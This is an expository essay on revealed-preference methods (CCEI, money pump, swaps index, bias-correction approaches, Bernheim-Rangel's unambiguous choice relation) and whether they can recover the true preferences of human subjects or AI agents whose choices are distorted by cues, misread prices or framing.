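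*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) proposes the *swaps index*, which doesn't need prices. For each choice, it counts the available options that a candidate ranking places above the chosen one. The index is the lowest total that any ranking achieves. A budget set contains infinitely many options, so there the index uses area instead of a count. In the example, a ranking that puts (1, 2) above (2, 1) must also put every bundle with at least 1 hour and 2 batches above (2, 1). The bundles among these that the agent could afford in week 2 fill a small triangle, about 4% of that week's budget set.

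### What a score of 0.8 means

Applied papers often describe an agent with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of its income. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a level of welfare that the agent could have reached with less money, but no utility is compatible with the agent's choices, so it is unclear what that welfare could be.

Polisson and Quah word this more carefully, and Echenique recommends their wording. For every continuous and increasing utility, there is at least one purchase where the agent could have reached the same utility for about 20% less. For at least one such utility, the possible saving is not materially more than 20% on any purchase. Because the first claim covers every such utility, an agent whose true utility is continuous and increasing must have overspent by that utility's standard at least once.

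Comparing scores is harder, as Echenique shows with two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. Under one set, the shopper spends 90% of the budget on the first good, and under the other, 10%. Alice acts on the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, because one clash between the two sets of tastes is enough to produce that score and further clashes don't lower it. The Houtman-Maks index does separate them, since the observer must discard one of Alice's ten purchases and five of Bob's. In another of Echenique's examples, an agent's two sets of tastes move further apart and its CCEI rises. This example is also a problem for Varian's index and the money pump.

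There is no natural pass mark either. Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", by analogy with statistical significance, and acknowledged that the number had no real basis.

### Why no index is both continuous and accurate

An index is *accurate* if it gives a perfect score only to data that a continuous and increasing utility can rationalise. It is *continuous* if tiny changes in the data produce only tiny changes in the score. Chen and colleagues prove that no index has both properties.

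In their example, an agent has 12 credits and buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1), then (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). The bundle (2, 5) would have cost 9 credits at the first prices, and (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12 at the second. The purchases violate GARP, but only just, since the second comparison is a tie. If the first purchase moves slightly along its budget line, to (3.99, 4.02), it still costs 12 credits at the first prices but would cost 12.03 at the second. The agent couldn't have afforded it at the second prices, so GARP holds. Any smaller move in the same direction also removes the violation.

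An accurate index must therefore jump when the first purchase reaches (4, 4), and a continuous index must give the violation a perfect score. The CCEI is continuous, and any e below 1 removes the tie, so the score is 1 even though no increasing utility fits the choices. The Houtman-Maks index is accurate, and it jumps from zero discarded observations to one. The money pump index is also accurate, since a trader could extract 3 credits from this agent despite its perfect CCEI.

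The practical damage is limited. Chen and colleagues show that if the CCEI, Varian's index or the swaps index gives a perfect score to data that violate GARP, arbitrarily small changes to the purchases would make the data consistent. They also show that the conflict disappears for some narrower classes of utility, such as the expected utilities of an agent that dislikes risk. But if many of the systems under study are near a borderline like (4, 4), the index used will affect how they compare, and there seems to be no principled way to choose one.

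### When no utility fits best

The plan to keep the best-fitting ranking can fail because such a ranking may not exist. Each index comes from a *loss function*, which measures how badly a particular utility explains the data. The index is the lowest value that the loss can approach. Chen and colleagues prove that when data violate GARP, no continuous and increasing utility reaches this value for Varian's index or the swaps index. For the CCEI, one reaches it only in rare cases.

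The two 5-credit purchases show why. A utility that makes the week 1 purchase of (1, 2) exactly optimal must rank it strictly above (2, 1), which was cheaper that week. By continuity, it also ranks some bundle slightly smaller than (1, 2) above (2, 1). In week 2 this bundle cost a little less than 4 credits, so the agent wasted a little more than 20% of its 5. Other utilities can bring the waste closer to 20%, but none reaches it. Utilities that make the week 2 purchase optimal approach the same limit but rank the two bundles in the opposite order.

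Chen and colleagues address this problem by looking for agreement among all utilities that fit nearly as well as possible. A bundle x is *robustly preferred* to y if there is some utility v such that every utility that fits at least as well as v gives x at least as high a value as y. This relation is easy to compute for the CCEI. The observer finds the critical fraction, keeps the revealed preferences that survive when budgets shrink by it, and chains them together with the principle that more is better. If a violation remains at the critical fraction, the observer keeps only the strict comparisons.

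The result depends on the index. In the two-purchase example, each bundle is robustly preferred to the other under the CCEI, so the observer would conclude that the agent is indifferent between them. Under Varian's index, neither bundle is robustly preferred, because the utilities that come close to the best fit rank the two bundles differently.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on their 267 households, after dropping a few that scored very poorly. They asked how much a household's other drinks would have to increase to make up for a 25% cut in soda. The method gives each household two figures. The household robustly prefers its original drinks if the increase is below the lower figure, and the new combination if it is above the upper one. With Varian's index, the median lower figure was a 10% increase and the median upper figure was 63%. At a 40% increase, about four households in ten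 robustly preferred the new combination, one in ten preferred the original, and the method could not rank the two for the remaining half.

The CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index gave broadly similar results, though Varian's index gave narrower bounds than the CCEI for 92% of households. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of index, but it doesn't test the assumption all three share, that a household's true utility is among those that fit its purchases nearly as well as possible.

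### Scores that random choices would also earn

A high score is weak evidence if an agent choosing at random would also get one. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this concern to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines. In 1987 Stephen Bronars turned the concern into a standard check. The observer simulates many agents that choose uniformly at random from the study's budgets. The share of these agents that violate GARP is the *power* of the test.

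In the earlier two-week example, an agent has 12 credits and faces prices (2, 1) in week 1 and (1, 2) in week 2. The budget lines cross at (4, 4), so the agent violates GARP only if it buys more than 4 hours in week 1 and more than 4 batches in week 2. A random purchase meets each condition a third of the time. Only one random agent in nine therefore violates GARP, so passing the test is almost no evidence that an agent has a utility.

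Larger experiments can detect random choices much more reliably. With the budgets in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, 99.9% of simulated random agents failed the revealed preference test. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), the chance that random choices would pass ranged from 43% for one partial test to about 1 in 10 million for one of the full tests.

More goods make the problem worse. Crawford and Tian measure the share A of all possible spending patterns that satisfy GARP, which is also the probability that random spending passes. For T observations and K goods, they prove that

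A ≥ 1 − C exp(−cK),

where C depends only on T, and c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on K. The theorem assumes that relative prices stay within fixed bounds and keep varying as the number of goods grows.

A violation requires a cycle of purchases in which each bundle was affordable when the agent bought the one before it. In any such cycle, at least one bundle must be affordable at prices that are higher on average, relative to the budget, than when the agent bought it. An agent that spends at random usually divides its budget among many goods, so the bundle's cost rises roughly in line with average prices and it becomes too expensive. The bundle stays affordable only if the agent happened to concentrate its spending on goods that are cheaper at the new prices, which becomes exponentially less likely as goods are added.

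Crawford and Tian's simulations used prices as varied as those in grocery data from Denver. With 10 observations, more than 90% of random spending patterns passed once there were 9 goods. With 50 observations, 95% passed at 20 goods. An AI shopping agent that buys from a long catalogue could therefore score close to 1 while choosing at random.

The observer can restore some power by assuming that preferences within one group of goods don't depend on purchases in the others. With 24 goods and 10 observations, nearly all random spending passes GARP. When the goods are split into six groups of four and each group is also tested separately, only 7% passes. However, a failure might mean only that the added assumption about the agent's utility was wrong.

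A test with high power against random choice can still have little power against a particular distortion. Echenique gives an example with three goods, in which an agent spends 98% of its budget on good 2 in the first purchase and 98% on good 3 in the second. The first prices are (1, 1, 0.1). The agent's CCEI is about 0.2 if the second prices are (1, 0.1, 1), but it passes GARP if they are (0.1, 1, 1). The two designs differ only in how the goods are labelled, so random agents fail equally often in both, and Bronars' check would rate them the same. An observer worried about a particular distortion should simulate agents that have it.

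### Whether a score carries over

If a consistency score measured a general ability to act on one's preferences, an agent that scored well in one setting should score well in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this on 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They compared two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases with 22 investment decisions the same customer made in an experiment. The average CCEI was 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment. But individual customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated, whether measured by the CCEI, the Houtman-Maks index, the money pump index or a fourth index.

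Scores were more strongly correlated between similar tasks. In a second experiment with 302 customers, scores on decisions about risk had a correlation of 0.41 with scores on sharing money and 0.31 with scores on buying food. Within the supermarket, correlations between scores for different kinds of food or different years were below 0.2.

This may be partly because behaviour differed between the two settings despite similar averages. The researchers also compared each person's CCEI with the scores obtained by shuffling that person's spending shares across budgets. By this test, 77% of participants were approximate utility maximisers in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket. The supermarket budgets were also harder to reconstruct, so measurement error may have weakened the correlation.

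The subjects were people, and an AI system might be more uniform. Still, the result removes a reason to assume that a language model's CCEI in a budget experiment will hold when the model shops for someone.

### Size of inconsistency and distance from the truth

All of these indices compare choices with one another. The view also requires the utility that makes the choices look least mistaken to be close to the true one. Lu and Netzer (2023), in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice*, identify a condition under which this holds for the swaps index. If the agent is always at least as likely to choose a better option as a worse one, its true ranking has the lowest possible swaps score.

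Suppose an agent usually chooses the best bundle but sometimes picks uniformly at random from its budget set. If we draw two bundles at random from a budget set, the chance that the second is better than the first is one half under any ranking, ignoring ties. The random choices therefore add the same amount to every candidate's score. The other choices are optimal under the true ranking, so no candidate can score better than the true ranking.

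The condition can fail even for mistakes that look random. If an agent always spends its whole budget but sometimes divides it at random, it buys some poor bundles on the budget line but never the better ones inside it. The swaps index distorts the ranking to fit these choices. Lu and Netzer suggest that treating the options as ways of dividing the budget may solve this case. Limited attention can also break the condition, and that is harder to fix. For the CCEI and Varian's index, Lu and Netzer point out that prices need not match what the agent values, and that work interpreting these indices as distances from a preference offers no comparable guarantee.

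A systematic distortion can produce a better score than random error. Suppose a system's true ranking of three tasks is A, B, C, and an observer offers the system each pair 100 times.

| Pair | Choices with random error | Choices when a cue favours C |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 80, B 20 | A 80, B 20 |
| B or C | B 80, C 20 | B 10, C 90 |
| A or C | A 80, C 20 | A 10, C 90 |
| Best-fitting ranking | A, B, C | C, A, B |
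| Choices that contradict it | 60 of 300 | 40 of 300 |

With random error, the observer finds 60 contradictions but still recovers the true ranking. The cue produces only 40 contradictions, yet it leads the observer to rank the system's worst task first. Someone who took the lower count as a sign of reliability would trust the wrong ranking more.

The CCEI has the same weakness. The earlier system that always overweights computing time wastes a fifth of its budget by the standard of its true utility, but its choices are consistent, so its CCEI is 1. The system that overweights whichever good is more expensive wastes just as much at prices (2, 1) and (1, 2), but its choices are inconsistent, and its CCEI is 0.8. A low CCEI therefore shows that some distortion or error is present, but a high CCEI does not limit how large it is.

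Data from human subjects support the same conclusion. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, reanalysed three large experiments on risky choices. They found that expected utility described some people with a CCEI close to 1 much better than others, and that the CCEI was not very sensitive to choices of dominated gambles.

The best-fitting utility can still be the true one under some systematic distortions. Lanier and colleagues consider an agent that values both goods and unspent money. They prove that the most money a trader could extract from the agent equals the least that the agent can have wasted under any utility. To recover the true utility, they assume it is among those that minimise this waste. The assumption holds if the agent misperceives prices but the perceived prices have the same long-run distribution as the real ones, for example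 because the agent works from an outdated price list. An agent that always believes computing time costs half its real price doesn't meet this condition.

The tolerance that defines the view raises the same problem. Suppose an observer of the two 5-credit purchases allows the agent to waste at most 20% on each. Every utility in the identified set then values (1, 2) and (2, 1) equally. If the observer allows 21%, the set includes utilities that rank the bundles either way. An observer who chooses the best fit uses the smallest tolerance consistent with the data, and so assumes that the system errs as little as its choices allow. For the system that always overweights computing time, that tolerance is zero, which excludes the true utility. A tolerance of 20% would include the true utility, but the system's choices would give the observer no reason to allow that much.

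## The view that a distortion can be estimated and removed

A shopping agent might work from last week's price list, or stop halfway between a suggested order and the one it prefers. An observer who knows about the distortion can work out what the agent would have chosen without it and run the usual tests on the corrected record, rather than treat the resulting inconsistencies as unexplained errors. On this view, an observer who knows only the general form of a distortion can still estimate its strength from the GARP violations it causes.

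### Correcting for a known distortion

Suppose that each week the agent fills in an order form to divide 12 credits between hours of computing time and batches of examples. The form's default order spends the whole budget on the more expensive good, and the agent moves only halfway from the default to the bundle it wants. At prices (2, 1) the default is (6, 0), and the agent orders (5, 2). At prices (1, 2) the default is (0, 6), and it orders (2, 5). At the prices where the agent placed each order, that order cost 12 credits and the other would have cost 9, so the orders violate GARP and have a CCEI of 0.75.

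The observer can reverse the halfway rule. If the order x lies halfway between the default d and the bundle the agent wants, that bundle is 2x − d, which is (4, 4) in both weeks. The corrected choices contain no violation, and the utility min(h, b) rationalises them. The observer learns that the agent wanted equal numbers of hours and batches in both weeks, although neither order contained them.

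*Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases* (Seror, 2024) describes the general procedure. Let φ be the rule that turns the undistorted choice x̃ into the recorded choice x. The observer applies the inverse rule, φ⁻¹, to each recorded choice and to every bundle in its budget set, which gives a corrected choice and a corrected budget set. In the example, the corrected budgets match the original ones because each default costs exactly 12 credits. Other rules change the prices or bend the budget line. Afriat's theorem applies to the corrected data if the line stays straight, and the observer can use Forges and Minelli's version for general budget sets if it bends.

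The method removes the estimated distortion φ and finds a utility v that fits the corrected choices. The recorded choices maximise a different function, v(φ⁻¹(x)), so the correction separates the as-if utility from the true one. As always with Afriat's theorem, v is not unique.

The procedure requires φ to be invertible, meaning that each recorded choice corresponds to exactly one undistorted choice. An agent that always submits the default form fails this requirement, since every preference would lead to the same order. An agent that rounds its order to whole units also fails it, but the observer can still narrow the undistorted choice to a small range. The halfway rule is invertible, and some orders would refute it. For example, an order for fewer than 3 hours at prices (2, 1) would imply that the agent wanted a negative number of hours.

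Misread prices are easier to handle because the observer knows the real prices and can apply the distortion to them. The distortion doesn't have to be invertible. If an agent ignores everything after the decimal point, it reads both 4.10 and 4.90 as 4, and the observer uses 4 in the test. Buecheler and colleagues model a sales cue as a hidden discount. If that is how the cue works, the observer can lower the product's price by the surcharge they measured.

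An agent that misreads prices may plan a bundle that it can't afford. Quah and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand*, assume that the agent keeps to its planned spending on each good and accepts whatever quantity this buys. If the agent sets aside 6 credits for batches that it believes cost 1 credit each but that actually cost 2, it receives 3 batches instead of the 6 it intended to buy. The observer recovers the intended quantity by dividing the spending by the perceived price.

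### Estimating the strength of a bias

Usually the observer doesn't know the distortion exactly. Seror assumes that it belongs to a family φ(·; β), where β stands for one or more unknown parameters, and estimates β in four steps:

1. Pick a value of β and use the inverse of φ(·; β) to compute the choices that the agent would have made without the distortion.
2. Transform the budgets in the same way.
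3. Compute a consistency index, such as the CCEI, for the corrected data.
4. Repeat for other values of β, and keep the value that gives the highest index.

On this view, a bias distorts an agent's choices without being part of its preferences. The bias should therefore produce a regular pattern of violations in revealed preference tests, and the right correction should remove them.

Seror's main family generalises the halfway rule. For each good k, with default amount d_k, the recorded amount is

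x_k = m_k x̃_k + (1 − m_k) d_k,

or zero if this would be negative. When m_k is 1 there is no distortion. Below 1, the agent stays too close to the default, which Seror calls inattention. Above 1, the agent exaggerates the difference between its choice and the default, which Seror calls salience thinking. The psychology of salience concerns features that attract attention by contrast. In a well-known example from Kahneman and Tversky, people are more willing to make a trip to save $5 on a $15 calculator than to save $5 on a $125 jacket.

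Suppose the observer of the order forms knows the defaults but not how far the agent moves from them. The table shows the correction for four values of m, the same for both goods.

| m | Corrected choice at prices (2, 1) | Corrected choice at prices (1, 2) | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2) | (2, 5) | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | (4.67, 2.67) | (2.67, 4.67) | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 1 |
| 0.25 | (2, 8) | (8, 2) | 1 |

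The index reaches 1 at m = 0.5 and stays at 1 for smaller values of m. When several values of m tie, Seror selects the one closest to 1, which represents the weakest bias. Here that is 0.5, the correct value for the halfway agent.

But an agent with the utility √h + √b would want (2, 8) and (8, 2), and if it moved only a quarter of the way from the default, it would submit the same two orders. This agent wants much more of whichever good is cheaper, while the other wants equal numbers at both sets of prices. Both corrections give perfect consistency, so the only reason to choose one over the other is the assumption that the bias is as weak as the data allow.

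### Results from a portfolio experiment and a supermarket

Seror applied the method to an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which 1,182 adults each made 25 investment decisions. Each time, they divided points between two accounts by moving a pointer along a budget line, and a random draw with equal odds decided which account would pay out. Putting the same number of points in both accounts removed all risk. Seror fitted a single m to each person and tried two defaults: the riskless allocation and the pointer's random starting position.

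With the riskless default, the average CCEI rose from 0.88 to more than 0.99, and the fifth percentile rose from 0.60 to 0.99. With the pointer's starting position as the default, the average rose only to 0.95. Seror found a similar pattern using a form of the money pump index in which 1 means no violations. The average rose from 0.83 to more than 0.99 with the riskless default and to 0.92 with the starting position.

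Seror describes this as explaining more than 99% of violations. This overstates the result because the figure comes from the average indices, which measure the severity of violations rather than how many remain. Still, a rise from 0.88 to above 0.99 removes more than nine-tenths of the average shortfall from 1.

With the riskless default, the median m was about 2.3. Seror classifies about 75% of participants as salience thinkers and the other 25% as inattentive. Some of the inattentive group may have no bias, since the rule for ties assigns m = 1 to anyone whose original choices were consistent.

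The correction also lowered the average estimate of risk aversion. Seror fitted the same utility formula before and after the correction, and the average fell from 0.94 to 0.79 when the CCEI guided the correction, or to 0.75 with the money pump index. In the original data, women scored 0.26 higher than men, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and income. This gap fell to 0.03 or 0.11, depending on the index. The gap between participants aged 65 or over and those under 35 fell from 0.48 to 0.03 or 0.12. Seror concludes that part of the apparent difference in attitudes to risk is a difference in bias.

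The fall in average risk aversion is hard to reconcile with the formula. When m is above 1, the correction moves a participant's choices towards the riskless allocation, which should make the participant look more risk-averse. Seror explains the fall by saying that some participants keep the riskless option in mind and stay close to it, but that behaviour corresponds to values of m below 1, and most of the estimates are above 1. The results show that a correction can substantially change conclusions about preferences, but they are less convincing as evidence of the participants' true attitudes to risk.

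The second dataset records two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. Here the default is each household's memory of its past purchases, weighted toward recent weeks and weeks with similar prices. The average CCEI rose from 0.97 to almost exactly 1, and the average m was 2.6.

There was little inconsistency to explain in this case. Seror also suggests, from the estimated parameters, that households may have zero in mind as their default. A default of zero can't account for the improvement, because the correction then divides each quantity by m and multiplies each price by m, so the cost of every bundle stays the same and so does every violation. The improvement must have come from remembered purchases that were not zero.

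### Whether the correction could fit anything

A method that searches for the most consistent version of the data might succeed because the corrected budgets make violations difficult. Seror checks for this with Bronars' test, which measures how often random choices violate GARP. In the portfolio experiment, random choices essentially always violated it, on both the original and the corrected budgets. In the supermarket data, 22% of random choices violated it before the correction and about 20% after, so those budgets were a weak test even before they were corrected.

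This check measures how easily random choices fail once a correction is in place, not how easily the method could have found a correction for them. With the riskless default, it can always find one, because every corrected choice moves towards the riskless allocation on its own budget line as m grows. Riskless allocations pay the same from both accounts, so anyone who prefers more money ranks them in the same order, and choices close enough to them have a CCEI close to 1. A large enough m therefore brings the CCEI arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the person chose.

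If the default in the earlier example is now (4, 4) in both weeks, setting m = 10 turns the orders (5, 2) and (2, 5) into (4.1, 3.8) and (3.8, 4.1). The CCEI rises from 0.75 to 0.975, although the correction has done little more than shrink the difference between the orders.

This may partly explain why the riskless default did so much better than the pointer's starting position, which varied at random and so had no common ranking. It also makes the size of m important. At the 95th percentile m was 9.99, which suggests that the search was capped at 10. A stricter test would also fit m to simulated random choosers and check whether real participants needed much smaller values.

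### Recovering utility when the agent misreads prices

Lanier and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming a particular kind of distortion. They consider an agent with *quasilinear* utility, meaning that it values a bundle x at U(x) − p·x when prices are p. Each unspent credit is therefore worth one unit of utility, and the agent has no fixed budget. The agent chooses the best bundle for the prices it perceives, which may differ from the actual prices.

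The agent in the earlier example bought (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) in week 1 and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) in week 2, paying 5 credits each time when the other bundle cost 4. The week 1 purchase is optimal only if U(1, 2) exceeds U(2, 1) by at least 1, and the week 2 purchase only if U(2, 1) exceeds U(1, 2) by at least 1. No utility satisfies both conditions, and every utility implies a total waste of at least 2 units across the two weeks. A trader could extract the same amount from the agent, as measured by the money pump index.

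The equality holds in general. With T purchases, the trader sells the agent the bundles it wants in the order it wants them, but buys the same bundles on the market in some other order σ. The *total money pump* is the trader's profit under the best such order:

TMP = the maximum over σ of Σ_t p_t·(x_t − x_σ(t)).

For any U, the agent's waste in week t is the highest possible value of U(x) − p_t·x minus the value the agent obtained. Lanier and colleagues prove that the total money pump equals the smallest total waste across all continuous, increasing and concave functions U.

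One half of the proof shows that the waste can't be smaller than the money pump. In week t the agent could have bought the trader's bundle x_σ(t), so its waste that week is at least the value of that bundle minus the value of its own. When we add these differences over all weeks, the U terms cancel because the trader buys the same bundles as the agent, and only the trader's profit remains.

The other half of the argument uses the trader's own purchases under the best order. Nobody could profit by reordering them again, since the trader would already have used any more profitable order. Purchases with this property are known to maximise some quasilinear utility. Under that utility, the agent's waste exactly equals the trader's profit. The observer can find the utility by linear programming, using inequalities like Afriat's with an allowance for waste in each week.

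The best-fitting utilities are therefore those that make the trader's purchases optimal. This connects the money pump to misread prices. Suppose the prices the agent perceives are wrong in any given week but have the same distribution as the real prices over the long run. Matching each bundle with the prices the agent perceived when choosing it then gives the right distributions of prices and bundles, so the trader could use this reordering. Every choice in it is optimal under the true utility, so no further reordering would be profitable. The true utility must then be among those that minimise waste.

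Lanier and colleagues also show that, with enough data, only one utility minimises waste, up to an added constant, if purchases cover a connected range of bundles. The observer's estimate then converges to the true utility as observations accumulate, even though the observer never sees the perceived prices. A similar result holds for an agent that picks one product from a list, provided the prices vary over a connected range. In both cases the observer learns differences in utility, measured in money, as well as a ranking. GARP alone could not supply the differences, which come from the assumption that every credit has the same value to the agent.

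### Which misreadings qualify

An agent whose price list is always a few weeks old meets the condition, as long as prices don't drift over time. So does an agent that updates its list only occasionally, if the timing of its updates is unrelated to the prices. Lanier and colleagues add an agent that guesses current prices by drawing at random from the prices that could plausibly follow the last ones it saw.

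They also calculate how much such an agent wastes, as a share of what it could save by buying its bundles at the best times rather than ignoring prices. Suppose prices keep 90% of their distance from the average from one week to the next, apart from random shocks. An agent that is one week out of date then wastes 10% of the possible savings, and one four weeks out of date wastes 34%. An agent that updates its list with probability one half each week wastes about 9%.

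Many plausible misreadings don't meet the condition. An agent that rounds every price down perceives prices that are too low on average. An agent that uses its best prediction of each price instead of a random draw perceives prices that vary too little, as does an agent that underreacts to extreme prices. *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game* (Engle-Warnick and Mishagina, 2016) found something like this in experiments where people divided money between themselves and someone else at varying prices. Its algorithm adjusted the prices until the violations of GARP disappeared, and for most subjects, moving the prices away from the extremes was enough.

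If the condition fails, the money pump may not reveal the failure. Suppose an agent believes that everything costs half its real price. It maximises U(x) − ½p·x, which is equivalent to maximising 2U(x) − p·x. Its choices are consistent with a utility of 2U, so no trader can profit from them, and the observer concludes that the agent values every bundle twice as much as it does.

Quah and Tserenjigmid show that assuming only that perceived prices are right on average can be too weak to rule anything out. They consider a group of consumers who share one utility function but perceive different prices, with the errors averaging to zero across the group for each good in every period. If everyone always spends something on at least two of the goods, misperceptions of those two prices can rationalise any pattern of spending. They prove this by choosing perceived prices that make revealed preferences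 run in only one direction through the data, so that no cycle can form. The same framework covers one consumer who makes several different choices at the same prices, as a language model may do when someone repeats a prompt.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, show how much the test's result can depend on where errors enter. They reanalysed a portfolio experiment in which most subjects failed the standard test of utility maximisation. They could not reject utility maximisation when they allowed for misread prices, but strongly rejected it when they instead allowed for slips in carrying out the decision. In each case they assumed that the errors averaged to zero. Both analyses used the same choices, so an observer who doesn't know which kind of error occurred can't say whether the subjects had utilities.

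### Three corrections for one violation

The main objection to this view is that different corrections can remove the same violation but yield different preferences. The agent's two 5-credit purchases are enough to show this.

| Assumed distortion | Corrected data | Ranking of the two bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Something distorted the week 2 purchase | (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) | (1, 2) above (2, 1) |
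| Something distorted the week 1 purchase | (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) | (2, 1) above (1, 2) |
| The agent used the other week's prices | (1, 2) at prices (2, 1), and (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) | Unranked |

If a sales cue determined the week 2 purchase, the observer should discard that purchase and keep the preference revealed in week 1. If the cue appeared in week 1, the observer should discard the week 1 purchase and keep the preference revealed in week 2. If the agent mixed up the two weeks' prices, it believed each week that the bundle it bought cost 4 credits and the other cost 5. Neither bundle is then revealed preferred to the other. With a quasilinear utility, the observer learns only that the bundles' values differ by no more than 1 credit.

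All three corrections raise the CCEI from 0.8 to 1, so maximising the index can't select one of them. Repeating the experiment doesn't help if the distortion returns each time. A hundred more weeks of the same alternating prices and purchases would be consistent with a cue that always appears at prices (2, 1), a cue that always appears at (1, 2), or a price list that is always one week old. These explanations predict different choices if prices stay the same for several weeks, but the record includes no such period.

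A distortion that never causes a violation is worse, because it gives the method nothing to fit. Quah and Tserenjigmid prove that a *stable* misperception, which multiplies the price of each good by the same factor every time, is undetectable. Suppose the true utility is min(h, b), and the agent always believes that an hour costs half its real price. With 12 credits and real prices of (1, 1), it plans to buy (8, 8), setting aside 4 credits for hours and 8 for batches, and it receives (4, 8). It receives two batches for every hour at any other prices too. Its purchases maximise min(2h, b), so they satisfy GARP, and an observer would conclude that it wants twice as many batches as hours. Correcting for the misperception halves the price of an hour and doubles the number of hours, which leaves every cost comparison unchanged. The CCEI is therefore 1 with or without the correction, and Seror's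 rule for ties would report no bias.

### Defending the choice of distortion

Seror accepts that choosing the right model of the distortion is an unresolved problem, but defends the method on practical grounds. The families have only a few parameters, each with a psychological meaning, so the observer can't invent a new correction for each violation. Seror also combined the two defaults from the portfolio experiment in one larger model, to see whether the estimates would reduce to one of the simpler models. They didn't clearly do so, but Seror favours the riskless default because its estimates were more closely related to participants' characteristics, such as age and education.

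Assuming a small family of distortions rules out many explanations of the choices, but it doesn't establish that the true one is among those left. Even a family with a single parameter may be flexible enough to make any data look consistent, as the riskless default shows.

Evidence from outside the dataset is a better defence. Seror used the supermarket data to estimate *left-digit bias*, the tendency to see $4.99 as much closer to $4 than to $5. In the model, a shopper perceives a price p as θp + (1 − θ)⌊p⌋, where ⌊p⌋ is the price rounded down to a whole number. With θ = 0.2, $4.99 looks like $4.20. The average estimate of θ was 0.83, close to the 0.78 that Strulov-Shlain found with a different method and different data. This bias alone did not explain all the violations, but the agreement between the two estimates is some reason to think that the method measured something real. A high consistency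 score would not have been, because the wrong correction might also have produced one.

A later paper, *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026), replaces the single bias with a library of twelve simple decision rules, such as avoiding the option with the worst possible outcome. Each rule recommends one of two lotteries or abstains, and the model estimates how often people follow each rule in different kinds of choice. These frequencies can be estimated because the rules disagree in different ways on different pairs of lotteries. Suppose people follow rules A, B and C with fixed probabilities, and all three rules make a recommendation. If only A recommends the left option and people choose it 50% of the time, they follow A 50% of the time. If A and C both recommend the left option in a similar pair and people choose it 70% of the time, they follow C 20% of the time and B the remaining 30%.

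Seror tested this model on thousands of lottery choices and included the kind of check that the earlier method lacked. He shuffled the data to remove any real pattern, and the model could not fit the result, while a more flexible rival fitted much of the noise. The two predicted the real data almost equally well, but the rule model kept its accuracy on a separate dataset, where the rival did much worse.

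These results are good evidence that an observer can estimate, without overfitting, how people choose. But the model describes behaviour as a mixture of rules, none of which has to maximise anything. About half of the weight went to rules that represent inattention. To recover a true utility from this model, an observer would still have to decide which of the remaining rules express what the person values and which are further distortions.

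## The view that weak restrictions recover part of the ranking

An observer who can't tell a sales cue from an outdated price list has no basis for choosing a correction. But the observer may accept a more general assumption about the distortion, such as that a better option is chosen over a worse one in at least some frames. On this view, such a restriction is enough to recover some comparisons, and the observer should leave the rest open. The identified set then contains several rankings, and the observer reports only the comparisons they share.

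### Comparisons that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice by its menu and its frame, such as the order of the options or the time of the choice. Their *unambiguous choice relation*, written P*, ranks x above y if the agent never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and the other options.

Suppose a language model picks a cloud service for a user, and its choice between A and B depends on their order.

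| Menu | Order | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A first | A |
| A, B | B first | B |
| A, C | Either | A |
| B, C | Either | B |
| A, B, C | A before B | A |
| A, B, C | B before A | B |

The model never picks C when A or B is available, so P* ranks both above C. It sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A, so P* leaves those two unranked. The model may not be indifferent between them, since the order effect could outweigh even a clear preference.

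P* isn't always transitive. Suppose a system picks A from {A, B}, B from {B, C}, C from {A, C}, and A from all three. P* ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C, because the system chose C from {A, C}. P* can't contain a cycle if the data cover every menu, though it can if the experimenter offers only pairs. If P* ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, it would rank another available option above whatever the system chose from {A, B, C}, which contradicts the definition of P*.

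Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no relation can rank more pairs than P* without overruling some choice. If a relation ranks x above y and never overrules a choice, the agent never chose y when x was available, so P* ranks x above y too.

They argue that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reflect anything deeper, and they don't present P* as a way to find a true utility. An observer who wants to treat P* as part of the true ranking must also assume that whenever x is truly better than y, the system chooses x at least once when y is available. P* then never reverses the true order of two options. This assumption allows severe distortion in most frames, provided that the system chooses the better option in at least one.

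Frames can also change how much weight a system puts on each good. Suppose a system's utility for h hours of computing time and b batches of examples is h^α × b^(1−α), and α varies between 0.4 and 0.6 with the wording of the prompt. The bundle (6, 6) always has utility 6, while the utility of (9, 3) ranges from about 4.7 to 5.8, so P* ranks (6, 6) higher. P* doesn't rank (6, 6) against (9, 4), because the utility of (9, 4) ranges from about 5.5 to 6.5. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* approaches an ordinary complete ranking as these inconsistencies shrink.

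The word "never" is a problem for language models because their answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. If a model picks C over A 1% of the time at random, 300 repetitions have a 95% chance of including at least one such choice, and P* would then leave the pair unranked. An observer could ignore rare exceptions, but would have to choose a cutoff for what counts as rare. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this approach and see conceptual problems with it.

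### Discarding suspect choices

P* ranks more pairs if the observer discards some of the data, because fewer choices can then contradict a comparison. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the agent had the wrong menu in mind, for instance because it overlooked an option or misjudged the consequences of choosing one. The evidence of such a mistake has to come from outside the choices.

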